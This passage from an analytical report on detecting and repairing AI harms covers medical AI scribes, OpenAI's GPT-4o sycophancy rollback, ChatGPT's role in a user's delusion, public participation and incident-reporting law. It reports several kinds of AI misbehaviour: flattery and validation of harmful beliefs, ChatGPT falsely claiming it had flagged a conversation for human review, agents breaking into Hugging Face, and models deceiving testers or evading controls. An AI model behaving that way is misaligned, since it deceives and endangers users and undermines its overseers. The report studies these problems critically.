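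A panel would match the two lists without knowing which list each item came from. Suppose the developer predicted 40 kinds of harm that occurred, the reports revealed 30, and 12 were on both lists. Together, the lists would contain 58. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from the sizes of two catches and the number of fish caught both times. Their method gives a total of 40 × 30 ÷ 12, or 100 kinds of harm, so both lists would have missed about 42. The estimate assumes that finding a harm one way doesn't make finding it the other way more likely. Obvious harms probably appear on both lists, in which case the true total would be higher.

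The study should also record how serious each harm was, how many people it hurt before anyone noticed, and how much work each method took. Severity matters because a method that finds many minor faults isn't necessarily better than one that finds only a few, including one that could kill a patient.

The hardest part would be crediting the developer for harms it prevented. If the developer predicts that the scribe will invent drug names and fixes the fault before release, nobody will report the fault, and the prediction will look like a false alarm. The researchers could check whether the fault was real by running the unfixed version on recordings, without putting its notes into patients' records.

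This design wouldn't work for catastrophes. If a system had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing one each year, 99.9% of years would pass without a catastrophe, whether the threat model was good or bad. Researchers could instead check the steps leading up to a catastrophe, for example whether anyone tried to misuse the model as the developer expected and whether the safeguards stopped them.

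## From a report to a change in the system

Whichever method uncovers a harm, someone still has to fix the system. That takes several steps, and a report can stall at any of them.

### The repair cycle

Patients often have to come off steroids gradually. Suppose an AI scribe sometimes records the first dose of a steroid prescription but leaves out the rest of the schedule, and four doctors at one hospital report the problem in a month.

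The hospital's staff first sort the month's reports, separating possible dangers from requests for bullet points. They give the four steroid reports top priority because stopping steroids suddenly can make a patient seriously ill. The supplier's engineers then try to reproduce the problem by running the original recordings through the scribe again. A language model can give a different answer each time, so they run each recording 20 times. If the schedule is missing from six of the 20 notes, they have a failure rate that a repair should lower.

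The engineers also need to find the cause. The scribe may have transcribed the doses incorrectly, or it may have transcribed them correctly and then cut them because it is instructed to keep plans short. Depending on the cause, the supplier can change the model or its instructions, or change the product so that doctors must confirm every dose. The hospital can also change its rules of use so that doctors type these schedules themselves, which is a nuisance but can start the same afternoon.

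The supplier should test the change on the recordings that failed and on many others, because a repair can break something else. Tortus AI, for example, found that one of its revisions caused more major hallucinations. After the release, staff watch for the same fault, especially when the supplier updates the underlying model. They also tell the four doctors what has changed, so that they can say whether the repair worked. The developer then adds the lost schedule to its threat model and standard tests, so that it checks every later version for this fault.

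### What doctors wrote about their scribes

In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried the sorting step on real comments from a large American hospital system. Doctors there could type a comment about any note drafted by Abridge's AI scribe. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 doctors used the scribe for 50,123 appointments and left 467 comments. Software grouped similar comments together, and the researchers removed 77 that were mostly praise, fragments or remarks unrelated to safety.

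Medication errors were the largest group, at 72 of the remaining 390 comments (18.5%). Doctors described misspelled drug names, wrong doses and missing instructions for tapering a drug. Other comments described notes that left out a discussion of the risks of surgery, confused a carer's medical history with the patient's, or listed conditions the patient didn't have. In a separate survey covering several scribes, 279 doctors raised many of the same problems, though some thought scribes prevented the typing mistakes doctors make while listening.

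The comments can't show how often the scribe made mistakes. Only 55 of the 470 doctors wrote any, and one of them wrote 151. The second-largest group of comments was about missing details in sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist wrote so many. The finding about medication depends less on any one doctor. When the researchers kept at most ten comments per doctor, 21 of the remaining 101 were still about medication.

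Doctors can also correct a mistake without mentioning it. If one draft in ten contained an error, the low end of what many British GPs reported, the American doctors would have seen about 5,000 faulty drafts and commented on fewer than one in twelve of them. Some of the 390 comments were only about wording or formatting, so the doctors may have reported an even smaller share of the dangerous errors.

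### What Canvas Medical did with 107 comments

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) follows clinicians' comments through to repairs. Canvas Medical, an American maker of patient-record software, developed Hyperscribe, a scribe that turns a conversation into separate entries in the record, such as a diagnosis or a prescription. Clinicians at practices that adopted it early sent 107 comments between September and December 2025.

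| Subject | Comments | Outcomes listed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or inadequate entries | 42 | 2 improvements, 2 requests for custom settings, 2 explanations to the customer |
| Words attributed to the wrong speaker | 8 | 1 improvement |
| Too much or too little detail | 18 | 5 explanations to the customer, 2 requests for custom settings |
| Controls and workflow | 22 | 3 improvements, 2 requests for new features |
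| Praise | 26 | None needed |

Some comments fall under more than one subject. The paper lists 19 outcomes, and only six are improvements. The four kinds of complaint add up to 90, so most complaints have no listed outcome. The number of outcomes may understate the work done, because one repair can deal with many complaints. But seven of the outcomes are explanations, which the company gave when it judged that the scribe was working as designed and the customer had expected something else.

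The complaints about speakers show the cycle working well. One clinician reported that the scribe had recorded a patient's account of her father's psychiatric problems as her own. Hyperscribe logs every stage of its work, so the engineers could trace the error to vague instructions at the stage that interprets the transcript. They rewrote the instructions to distinguish the patient, the clinician and relatives, and switched to speech recognition software better at telling voices apart. Only two more complaints of this kind followed. Because the team made both changes, nobody can tell which helped more.

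Comments also revealed that clinicians who had paused a recording couldn't stop it without resuming it first, a fault that no test of the notes would have found. The team redesigned the buttons. The paper mentions a more worrying problem, "cross-patient data contamination" with an unclear cause, only as an example of an issue that needs longer investigation. The paper doesn't report how that investigation ended.

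Between September and December, the share of comments reporting errors fell from 78.6% to 30.0%, while the share of positive comments rose from 14.3% to 45.0%. Shah and colleagues treat this shift as evidence that the process works. But as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December could produce these percentages. The share of error reports would also fall if satisfied clinicians began to comment more or unhappy ones stopped using the product, even if the scribe made as many errors as before.

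Canvas had a better measure of quality. Before releasing a new version, it ran the scribe on 823 cases, mostly from real appointments, and scored the notes against marking schemes. Twenty clinicians had spent 919 hours on this work, and each version cost about $3,600 to test. The median score stayed between 83% and 84% for the first four versions, although three of them included the kind of changes the team had made in response to comments. It rose to about 95% with the fifth version, which used newer underlying models.

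Repairing an uncommon fault can easily leave the median unchanged, and better buttons can't affect it at all. Even so, most of the measured improvement seems to have come from the new models, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. Canvas also paid for the study, and its staff or contractors developed Hyperscribe and wrote much of the paper.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer can act much faster when it already has a safe version to go back to. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025. Users soon complained that the chatbot flattered them absurdly. It told one person that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business, and others posted replies in which it encouraged people to stop taking their medication or endorsed conspiracy theories. By Sunday OpenAI had decided something was wrong, and that night it changed the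 model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gave a short explanation that week, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a longer one on 2 May. Sycophancy here means pleasing users at the expense of honesty, including by validating their doubts or fuelling their anger. Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, asked experienced staff to try the model, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to different versions. The automated results were good and the users liked the model. OpenAI's safety tests concentrated on harm that malicious users could do.

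Some of the staff who tried the model thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway because results from users were good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, add that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal channel to discuss the flattery. So OpenAI had already thought of the problem, and its published guidelines told models to avoid sycophancy. But its release process had no test for it, so staff who had concerns could support them only with their impressions.

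After the episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to that process. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good. OpenAI might let volunteers try some updates early, and it promised to announce even subtle changes. These commitments in effect revise the threat model by adding a harm that ordinary users can suffer without anyone attacking the system.

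The rollback only partly fixed the sycophancy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a version from late March that was also too sycophantic, because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### Approval ratings and reports of harm

OpenAI's explanation of the cause involves user feedback. During part of training, a model writes replies, several "reward signals" score them, and the model becomes more likely to write replies like the high-scoring ones. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

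OpenAI said this was one of several changes that had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together. It believed the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI reached a firmer conclusion internally, that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Neither of OpenAI's accounts describes retraining the model without the ratings, which would have shown how much they contributed.

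A rating records whether someone liked a reply at the time, while a report of harm describes what happened to a person as a result. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 people with doubtful business plans an encouraging reply, and another 1,000 a candid one. The encouraging reply gets 120 thumbs-up and the candid one 80, so training on ratings favours encouragement. If five of the encouraged people lose their savings six months later, any thumbs-up they gave still count in favour of the encouraging reply.

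Developers should also use ratings and reports differently. They can train a system to get higher ratings, but they should investigate reports. A developer that simply trained a chatbot to receive fewer reports might produce one that talks people out of complaining.

Ratings are still useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is much weaker evidence that nothing went wrong, as the high ratings for misleading conversations with Claude suggest.

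Developers can also look for harm without using either signal. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used reasoning models to find past conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and to judge whether ChatGPT had caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's guidelines. In one, ChatGPT responded to an ambiguous request with spreadsheet code that deleted entire rows of the user's data. But the method relies on people becoming unhappy during the conversation, so it may miss someone who sounds happier as a flattering delusion grows.

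### Delusions that built up over weeks

In May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the April update, ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks in a delusion that lasted about three weeks. According to Fortune (2025), he had no history of mental illness. He escaped the delusion with help from Google's chatbot, Gemini. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the whole exchange of more than a million words. His *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) describes how ChatGPT persuaded Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands and urged him to warn government agencies about security flaws.

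Brooks then tried to report ChatGPT so that OpenAI could protect other users. ChatGPT told him that it had marked the conversation for human review, which it had no ability to do. He wrote to OpenAI's support team, described severe psychological harm and offered the transcripts. The team replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him. When he objected, another message suggested that he give bad answers a thumbs-down, which would have reduced his report of harm to an approval rating.

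OpenAI had received other warnings. In March 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders got many emails from people who thought ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into them. But the company's investigators were searching conversations for problems such as fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, and weren't yet looking for psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the *New York Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Cases gathered by journalists can't show how common such crises are, or how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

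Dai and colleagues compare the response to these stories with the quick rollback in April. Complaints about flattery spread quickly on Twitter, where likes and reposts roughly showed how many people agreed. The accounts of delusions were long personal stories on Reddit and in magazines. This problem was also harder to fix, because it had built up over weeks of conversation and OpenAI couldn't remove it by withdrawing one update.

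Dai and colleagues also write that no OpenAI blog post has explicitly addressed these problems, but that claim is out of date. In October 2025, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which covers psychosis, mania and delusions. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating replies or giving advice. OpenAI trained the model to avoid affirming delusional beliefs, added reminders to take breaks, and redirected some sensitive conversations to safer models. It also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for future releases.

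OpenAI estimated that, in difficult conversations about mental health, the update cut the rate of replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65%. On a set of more than 1,000 hard test conversations, an automated grader rated the new model 92% compliant and the August version of GPT-5 27% compliant. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. These figures measure what ChatGPT writes, and OpenAI didn't report whether fewer users became delusional or went to hospital.

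Stanford psychiatrists who tested GPT-5 in October 2025 found it better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, but it still could not pick up harmful patterns across many exchanges. OpenAI has since worked on "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. They focus on self-harm and harm to others, so they may not help someone in Brooks's position.

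OpenAI also has to find the people who need help. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to review.

### Evidence gathered from outside

Outsiders can also make a problem harder for a company to dismiss by collecting data from people affected by an algorithm. Dai and colleagues describe two projects that did this. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, ran one of them, RegretsReporter, in 2020 and 2021, using a browser extension to gather information about YouTube videos that people regretted watching. YouTube had recommended a disproportionate share of these videos, and some of them broke the site's own rules. The problem was worst for people who didn't speak English.

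YouTube responded publicly to Mozilla's findings but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm, so Mozilla did not learn whether the findings had led to a fix. An outside organisation could repeat the measurement a year later, but any improvement might have other causes.

FairFare collects data on ride-hailing drivers' earnings to find out their average pay and how much companies underpay them. Drivers used the statistics to organise, and Dai and colleagues credit the project with a direct effect on legislation. New rules may help drivers more than a change the company can quietly reverse, but finding out whether drivers earned more would require later pay data.

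Both projects measured something the organisers had chosen in advance. This made the results easy to understand and use as evidence, but made the projects less likely than an open reporting system to find a problem nobody had thought of.

### Did anyone suffer less harm?

Reports can clearly lead to repairs. It is much harder to show that a repair made the fault rarer, and harder still to show that fewer people got hurt. A drop in complaints is weak evidence of either.

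A study from Kenya provides stronger evidence. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) tested AI Consult, a program that warns clinicians at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi about possible mistakes. In the first month, clinicians' comments helped Penda stop the program from asking for tests the clinics didn't offer. Staff who watched clinicians at work found that the program was often too slow to be useful, and engineers sped it up.

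Penda gave the program to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. For the others it ran silently, so that researchers could see which warnings it would have given. The study covered 39,849 visits. Doctors reviewed the records of 5,666 of those visits without knowing which clinicians had the program. Clinicians with the program made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

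This is good evidence that the program reduced errors, although OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it. It doesn't show that the clinicians' comments helped, because the study compared having the program with not having it. To test a repair, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to the repaired version or the old one over the same period. Clinicians would then check a random sample of notes from each group against the recordings, without knowing which version had produced each note. The researchers would also follow up patients to see who had been harmed.

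Such a test can measure errors with a reasonable amount of work. If a fault affects 2% of notes and the repair halves that rate, checking about 2,300 notes from each version gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Harm is much harder to measure. If one faulty note in 100 injures a patient, the repair reduces injuries from 2 in 10,000 appointments to 1 in 10,000, and the researchers would have to follow about 235,000 appointments for each version. Both sample sizes would be higher if some doctors' notes contained far more errors than others'.

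Testing whether a whole reporting system is worthwhile requires another comparison, because new models may improve the product even if nobody acts on the reports, as they did with Hyperscribe. A supplier could take all the faults reported in a month, repair a random half immediately and leave the rest for three months. A new model released in that time should affect both halves about equally, so a larger fall in how often the repaired faults occur would be evidence that acting on reports had helped. The supplier would have to limit the test to minor faults, because it could hardly justify leaving a wrong drug dose uncorrected for an experiment.

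## Who runs the assessment and who must act on it

When a supplier chooses which faults to repair, it also chooses which faults people must live with. Affected people might deserve a part in that choice because they know things the supplier doesn't, or because anyone exposed to a risk should have a say in whether it is acceptable. These are separate reasons, though people often treat them as one argument. A project can use what affected people know without giving them a say in which risks are acceptable.

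### Knowledge and legitimacy

According to the argument from knowledge, participation helps get the facts right. Birhane and colleagues warn that projects fail when they rest only on "technocratic or elite perspectives". Some cases described earlier support this. For example, a clinician noticed that Canvas Medical's scribe had given a patient her father's psychiatric history, and the London patient helped uncover his own false diagnosis.

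The argument from legitimacy is about who has the right to decide how much harm is acceptable. Most useful systems do some harm, so somebody has to make that decision. Better information can help them make it, but doesn't determine who they should be.

Suppose applicants' reports help a bank cut its wrongful refusals from 1,000 a year to 500. To prevent the other 500, staff would have to read every application, which would cost $2 million a year, and the bank decides against it. The reports have made the algorithm more accurate, so the argument from knowledge has succeeded. But the bank has also decided that preventing a wrongful refusal isn't worth $4,000, and no applicant had a say in that. Someone who lost two weeks' work because of a refusal might choose a higher figure.

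Conversely, a citizens' panel could vote fairly on an acceptable error rate for AI scribes even if none of its members knew that the scribe leaves out steroid schedules.

New technology could weaken the argument from knowledge. If software compared every note with its recording and caught more errors than doctors and patients do, a hospital would have less need to ask them what went wrong. But it would have just as much reason to ask whether they accept the remaining errors.

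### What critics say about consultation

Most critics of participatory projects accept both arguments but doubt that the projects live up to them. One worry is that consultation lends approval to a decision already made. Sherry Arnstein, whose ladder of participation Birhane and colleagues discuss, wrote that participation without power "allows the powerholders to claim that all sides were considered". Birhane and colleagues find an early example in the British Empire of the 1920s, where ruling through local chiefs made colonial power look participatory.

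When Ontario recently bought AI scribes, for example, officials could truthfully say that medical professionals had assessed the notes, although the notes' accuracy hardly affected the score. An organiser can guard against this by announcing in advance which decision is still open and publishing afterwards what the participants changed.

Another criticism is that companies profit from work that communities do. Birhane and colleagues quote a French poster from May 1968 that conjugates the verb "participate" and ends with "they profit". They also describe how the makers of ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, used more than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries to check about 14 million images. Workers like these often get neither credit nor the protections that research participants normally have.

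Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024), in *Provocation*, use an invented case to trace who benefits. Thuy, an activist in Vietnam, labels photographs of cultural objects to improve a company's image generator. The company pays her once and gives her no share in the data or the model. If it then charges for the generator, her community has to pay to use a product it helped improve. Vietnamese people who don't use the generator gain only if its pictures lead others to treat them better. They could also lose income, because a textbook publisher that can generate accurate pictures may stop paying Vietnamese people for advice. More realistic pictures also make impersonation easier, and the community depends on the company to prevent it.

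The case is speculative, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. Dalal and colleagues still want companies to involve marginalised groups, but think the companies should tell participants what they could gain and what those gains depend on.

The objection about unpaid work is weaker for individual reports, since people usually file them to get something fixed. It is stronger when the company learns from a report and the person gets nothing. For example, when Allan Brooks offered OpenAI the transcripts of his delusion, he got no useful reply.

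Birhane and colleagues also worry that participation could become a substitute for regulation. A company facing a proposed law could argue that the panels it already consults make the law unnecessary, but it can dissolve those panels at will, and they can't fine it. It would be hard to prove that this has happened with AI, because nobody knows which laws would otherwise have passed. The danger is smaller when the law requires the company to listen to affected people.

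### People affected only indirectly

Even a well-run consultation usually starts with a system's users or the people it makes decisions about. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) argues for including people who influence AI and are influenced by it but have no direct relationship to a system. Its examples include Hollywood writers, who went on strike partly over AI, and people whose online posts become training data.

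The paper adapts Arnstein's ladder to these groups. On the first rung, people have enough information to make a decision. On the second, they can give or refuse consent, and on the third, they have real agency over their relationship with AI. Each rung depends on the one below, so clicking "agree" on terms that nobody could reasonably understand doesn't count as consent.

The study drew on interviews with three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers. Three types of people emerged from them: the reluctant data contributor, the unsupported activist, and the well-intentioned practitioner who tries to arrange participation for others. Twelve interviews can reveal obstacles but not how common they are. Everyone interviewed had worked on AI, campaigned about it or contributed data in the previous two years, so the study provides less evidence about people who only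 live with the results.

An obvious objection is that this group has no limit. Ajmani and colleagues ask whether everyone is a stakeholder in a system open to the public, and accept that most people lack the technical knowledge to make an informed choice. A developer can't explain its model to everyone whose posts it collected, and if each had a veto, one person could stop the project.

Organisations can solve part of this problem by acting for their members. The writers could strike because they had a union. The moderators who run Reddit's forums made about 8,000 of them private in a protest that Ajmani and colleagues link to the company's dealings with AI firms. But someone who once posted a recipe online has no similar group to bargain for them.

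### The case for leaving decisions to specialists

Some risks are dangerous to discuss openly. To check a threat model for biological weapons, a panel would need to know which step the AI makes easier, and publishing that could help an attacker. The panel would also need scientific training that few people have.

But deciding how much risk to accept requires less secret information than working out how an attack would happen. A panel wouldn't need to learn anything about pathogens to decide that a one-in-10,000 annual chance of an attack that kills thousands is too high. It would have to trust specialists for the estimate, as judges and ministers often do. Stelling and colleagues found that companies rarely say in measurable terms how much risk they would tolerate, so the public currently has little to discuss. Outsiders can also report dangerous flaws privately through coordinated disclosure.

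Members of the public also disagree with one another. In a study described earlier, lay people who rated imagined harms barely agreed, so a different panel might make a different decision. This is a good reason to use large samples and publish how opinion divided, but not to let the developer decide. Its executives are also a small group, and different executives might choose differently.

The hardest objection is that a chatbot available worldwide has no single affected community, whereas a bank can list its loan applicants. Some decisions can vary by place. For example, an image generator could treat a picture of a cat's eye differently in Nigeria, and each hospital can set its own rules for an AI scribe. But releasing a model that could help someone start a pandemic puts everyone at risk, including people who have never heard of it. The argument from legitimacy applies most strongly to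 such decisions, but they are also the hardest to consult people about. Elected governments are the closest thing most people have to representatives here, though a law passed in New York also affects people who can't vote there.

### A human-rights critique

Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that the problem starts before anyone chooses whom to consult. They object to treating risk as an objective property of a model, because people decide which risks to name and measure. They also think words such as "mitigations" and "safeguards" draw attention to technical solutions and away from rights, accountability and remedies for the people harmed, such as correcting a record or paying compensation.

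One of their examples is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which news organisations described with phrases such as "out-of-control AI". A story about an escaped model can easily leave out the people involved. METR's investigation didn't cover governance, but it described several human decisions that contributed to the break-in. OpenAI later acknowledged that an internal team had noticed an agent from the experiment reaching the internet in May, about two months before the break-in.

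The example supports Domino and Weedon's point about accountability, but it doesn't show that studying the model is a distraction. OpenAI also needs to know whether its agents would do the same again under better supervision. Rights can conflict, too. A company that reads private chats to find users who are losing touch with reality may protect those users but intrude on everyone else's privacy.

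Their emphasis on remedy is useful for judging laws, because a law that requires companies to report incidents can still do nothing for the people those incidents hurt.

### Complaints and monitoring in the EU

The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities share enforcement of the AI Act, which starts on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain, even if they haven't been harmed (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 85*). The authority that receives a complaint must take it into account when deciding how to supervise companies.

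Complaints about ChatGPT go to the AI Office, because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model inside it. The office also covers AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, while national authorities handle most other systems, including a bank's loan algorithm. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the AI Office's general complaint form requires complainants to give their names and contact details, say in which country the incident happened, and describe the alleged breach in detail. A European with an experience like Brooks's would therefore have to argue that OpenAI had broken a rule, such as the ban on harmful manipulation, and not just describe the harm.

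The form can't be used to complain about breaches of the rules for general-purpose models, which include the duty of the most advanced models' developers to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Companies that build products on somebody else's model can complain about such breaches, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). They must give their names, and PPC Land notes that the model's developer can get access to the file, which may deter companies that depend on that developer. People with a professional connection to a developer can report anonymously through a third channel. Affected people have no equivalent way to challenge a developer's threat models, although those models can determine what risks they face.

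After a complaint, the AI Office may demand documents, inspect premises and impose fines, but it doesn't have to open an investigation. The amended text of the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the office four months to tell a national authority whether it will act on that authority's request. It sets no such deadline for replying to an individual. Someone who gets no answer can still use other legal remedies, such as going to court.

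Under the Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as those used to judge whether someone can repay a loan, must carry out the post-market monitoring described earlier whether or not anyone complains. They must also report serious incidents to the authorities. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) lists early warning and timely correction among the purposes of these reports.

In July 2026 the EU postponed its main rules for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision as the reasons. The postponement doesn't mention the articles on monitoring and incident reports, but those articles cover only high-risk systems, so they probably have little effect until the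 rules defining such systems apply.

Systems already in use when the high-risk rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that introduces a loan algorithm in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could avoid these duties for years.

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents, but it isn't always clear which incidents count. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

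### New York's law and NIST's framework

New York will let the public report AI incidents directly to the government, but only extreme ones. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a new office in the Department of Financial Services to accept reports of "critical safety incidents" from developers and the public.

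Developers must report such an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. California allows 15 days, as the law firm Davis Polk points out. If people are in immediate danger, a developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office must review developers' reports, but it only "may review" reports from the public.

The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

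- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true, where catastrophic means contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident
- a developer loses control of a model and somebody dies or gets hurt
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

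Hardly anyone outside the company could observe the last of these. The false diagnosis in London, a wrongful loan refusal and Brooks's delusion would not qualify. Members of the public who report an incident must also explain why it qualifies. The Institute for Law & AI finds it unclear whether even the Hugging Face break-in would trigger the reporting laws of New York, California or Illinois.

If a developer with revenue above $500 million fails to report, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law doesn't give individuals a new right to sue, though it leaves their existing rights intact. The office faces no consequence if it ignores a report from the public. From 2028 it must publish yearly totals, but only for incidents it has reviewed, so an unread report wouldn't be counted. The reports are exempt from freedom-of-information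 requests.

NIST's 2023 risk framework covers far more kinds of harm but is voluntary, and NIST does not penalise organisations that ignore it. It recommends that organisations let users and affected communities report problems and appeal against a system's decisions, and that they use this feedback when evaluating the system. It also recommends telling affected communities about incidents and errors.

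New York's law could give such standards a little more force. Large developers must describe how they incorporate national standards into their safety frameworks, and the attorney general can penalise a developer that doesn't follow its own framework. But these rules apply only to catastrophic risks, so they wouldn't help a patient get a false entry corrected.

| Rule | Who may report | Who must respond | If nobody does | Applies from |
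|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU right to complain | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach | The AI Office or a national authority must take the complaint into account | The person can use other legal remedies | 2 August 2026 |
| EU monitoring of high-risk systems | The provider must report serious incidents | The provider investigates and the authority follows up | The provider can face a fine | In practice, probably December 2027 or August 2028 |
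| NIST framework | Users and affected communities | Organisations that choose to follow it | No penalty | Voluntary since 2023 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers must; the public may | The office must review developers' reports | Large developers that don't report face penalties; an ignored public report has no consequence | 1 January 2027 |

### Reporting incidents beyond the largest models

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) summarise their memo responding to New York's law, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They argue that a threshold based on computing power can't account for AI agents, because a small model that can control a computer may do more damage than a larger one that only answers questions. They would judge risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can operate.

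Matias and Zhang also point out that developers can't observe what happens to open models, which people can download and run themselves. They therefore want reports from everyone along the supply chain, including the organisations that put the models to use. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that open models could power a worm, a program that spreads from device to device, and that the worm could adapt its strategy as it spread. The models' developers might never learn of such an attack, and the people it harms may be the first to know about it, which strengthens the argument from knowledge.

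Matias and Zhang argue that the law gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting. For example, a developer's deadline starts only when it has enough evidence to believe that an incident has occurred, so a developer that investigates less may have less to report. They recommend making reports cheaper to file, setting strict rules on conflicts of interest, and adopting common standards for incident reports and the analysis that follows. They think investigators also face a problem with reinforcement learning, which trains models through rewards, because it can encourage models to mislead testers and no reliable method exists for preventing this.

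They say the law requires regular audits, but the amended version doesn't, so outside checks are weaker than they suggest. Their proposed criteria would also be harder to apply than a computing threshold. A developer can calculate how much computing power it used, but two companies could easily disagree about how independent the same agent is. Wider reporting would also add work for an office that doesn't yet have to read what the public sends.

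New York could adopt some of these ideas without passing another law. The office can write rules and add reporting requirements, so it could create a standard form and commit to reading every public report. Only the legislature can change the computing threshold.
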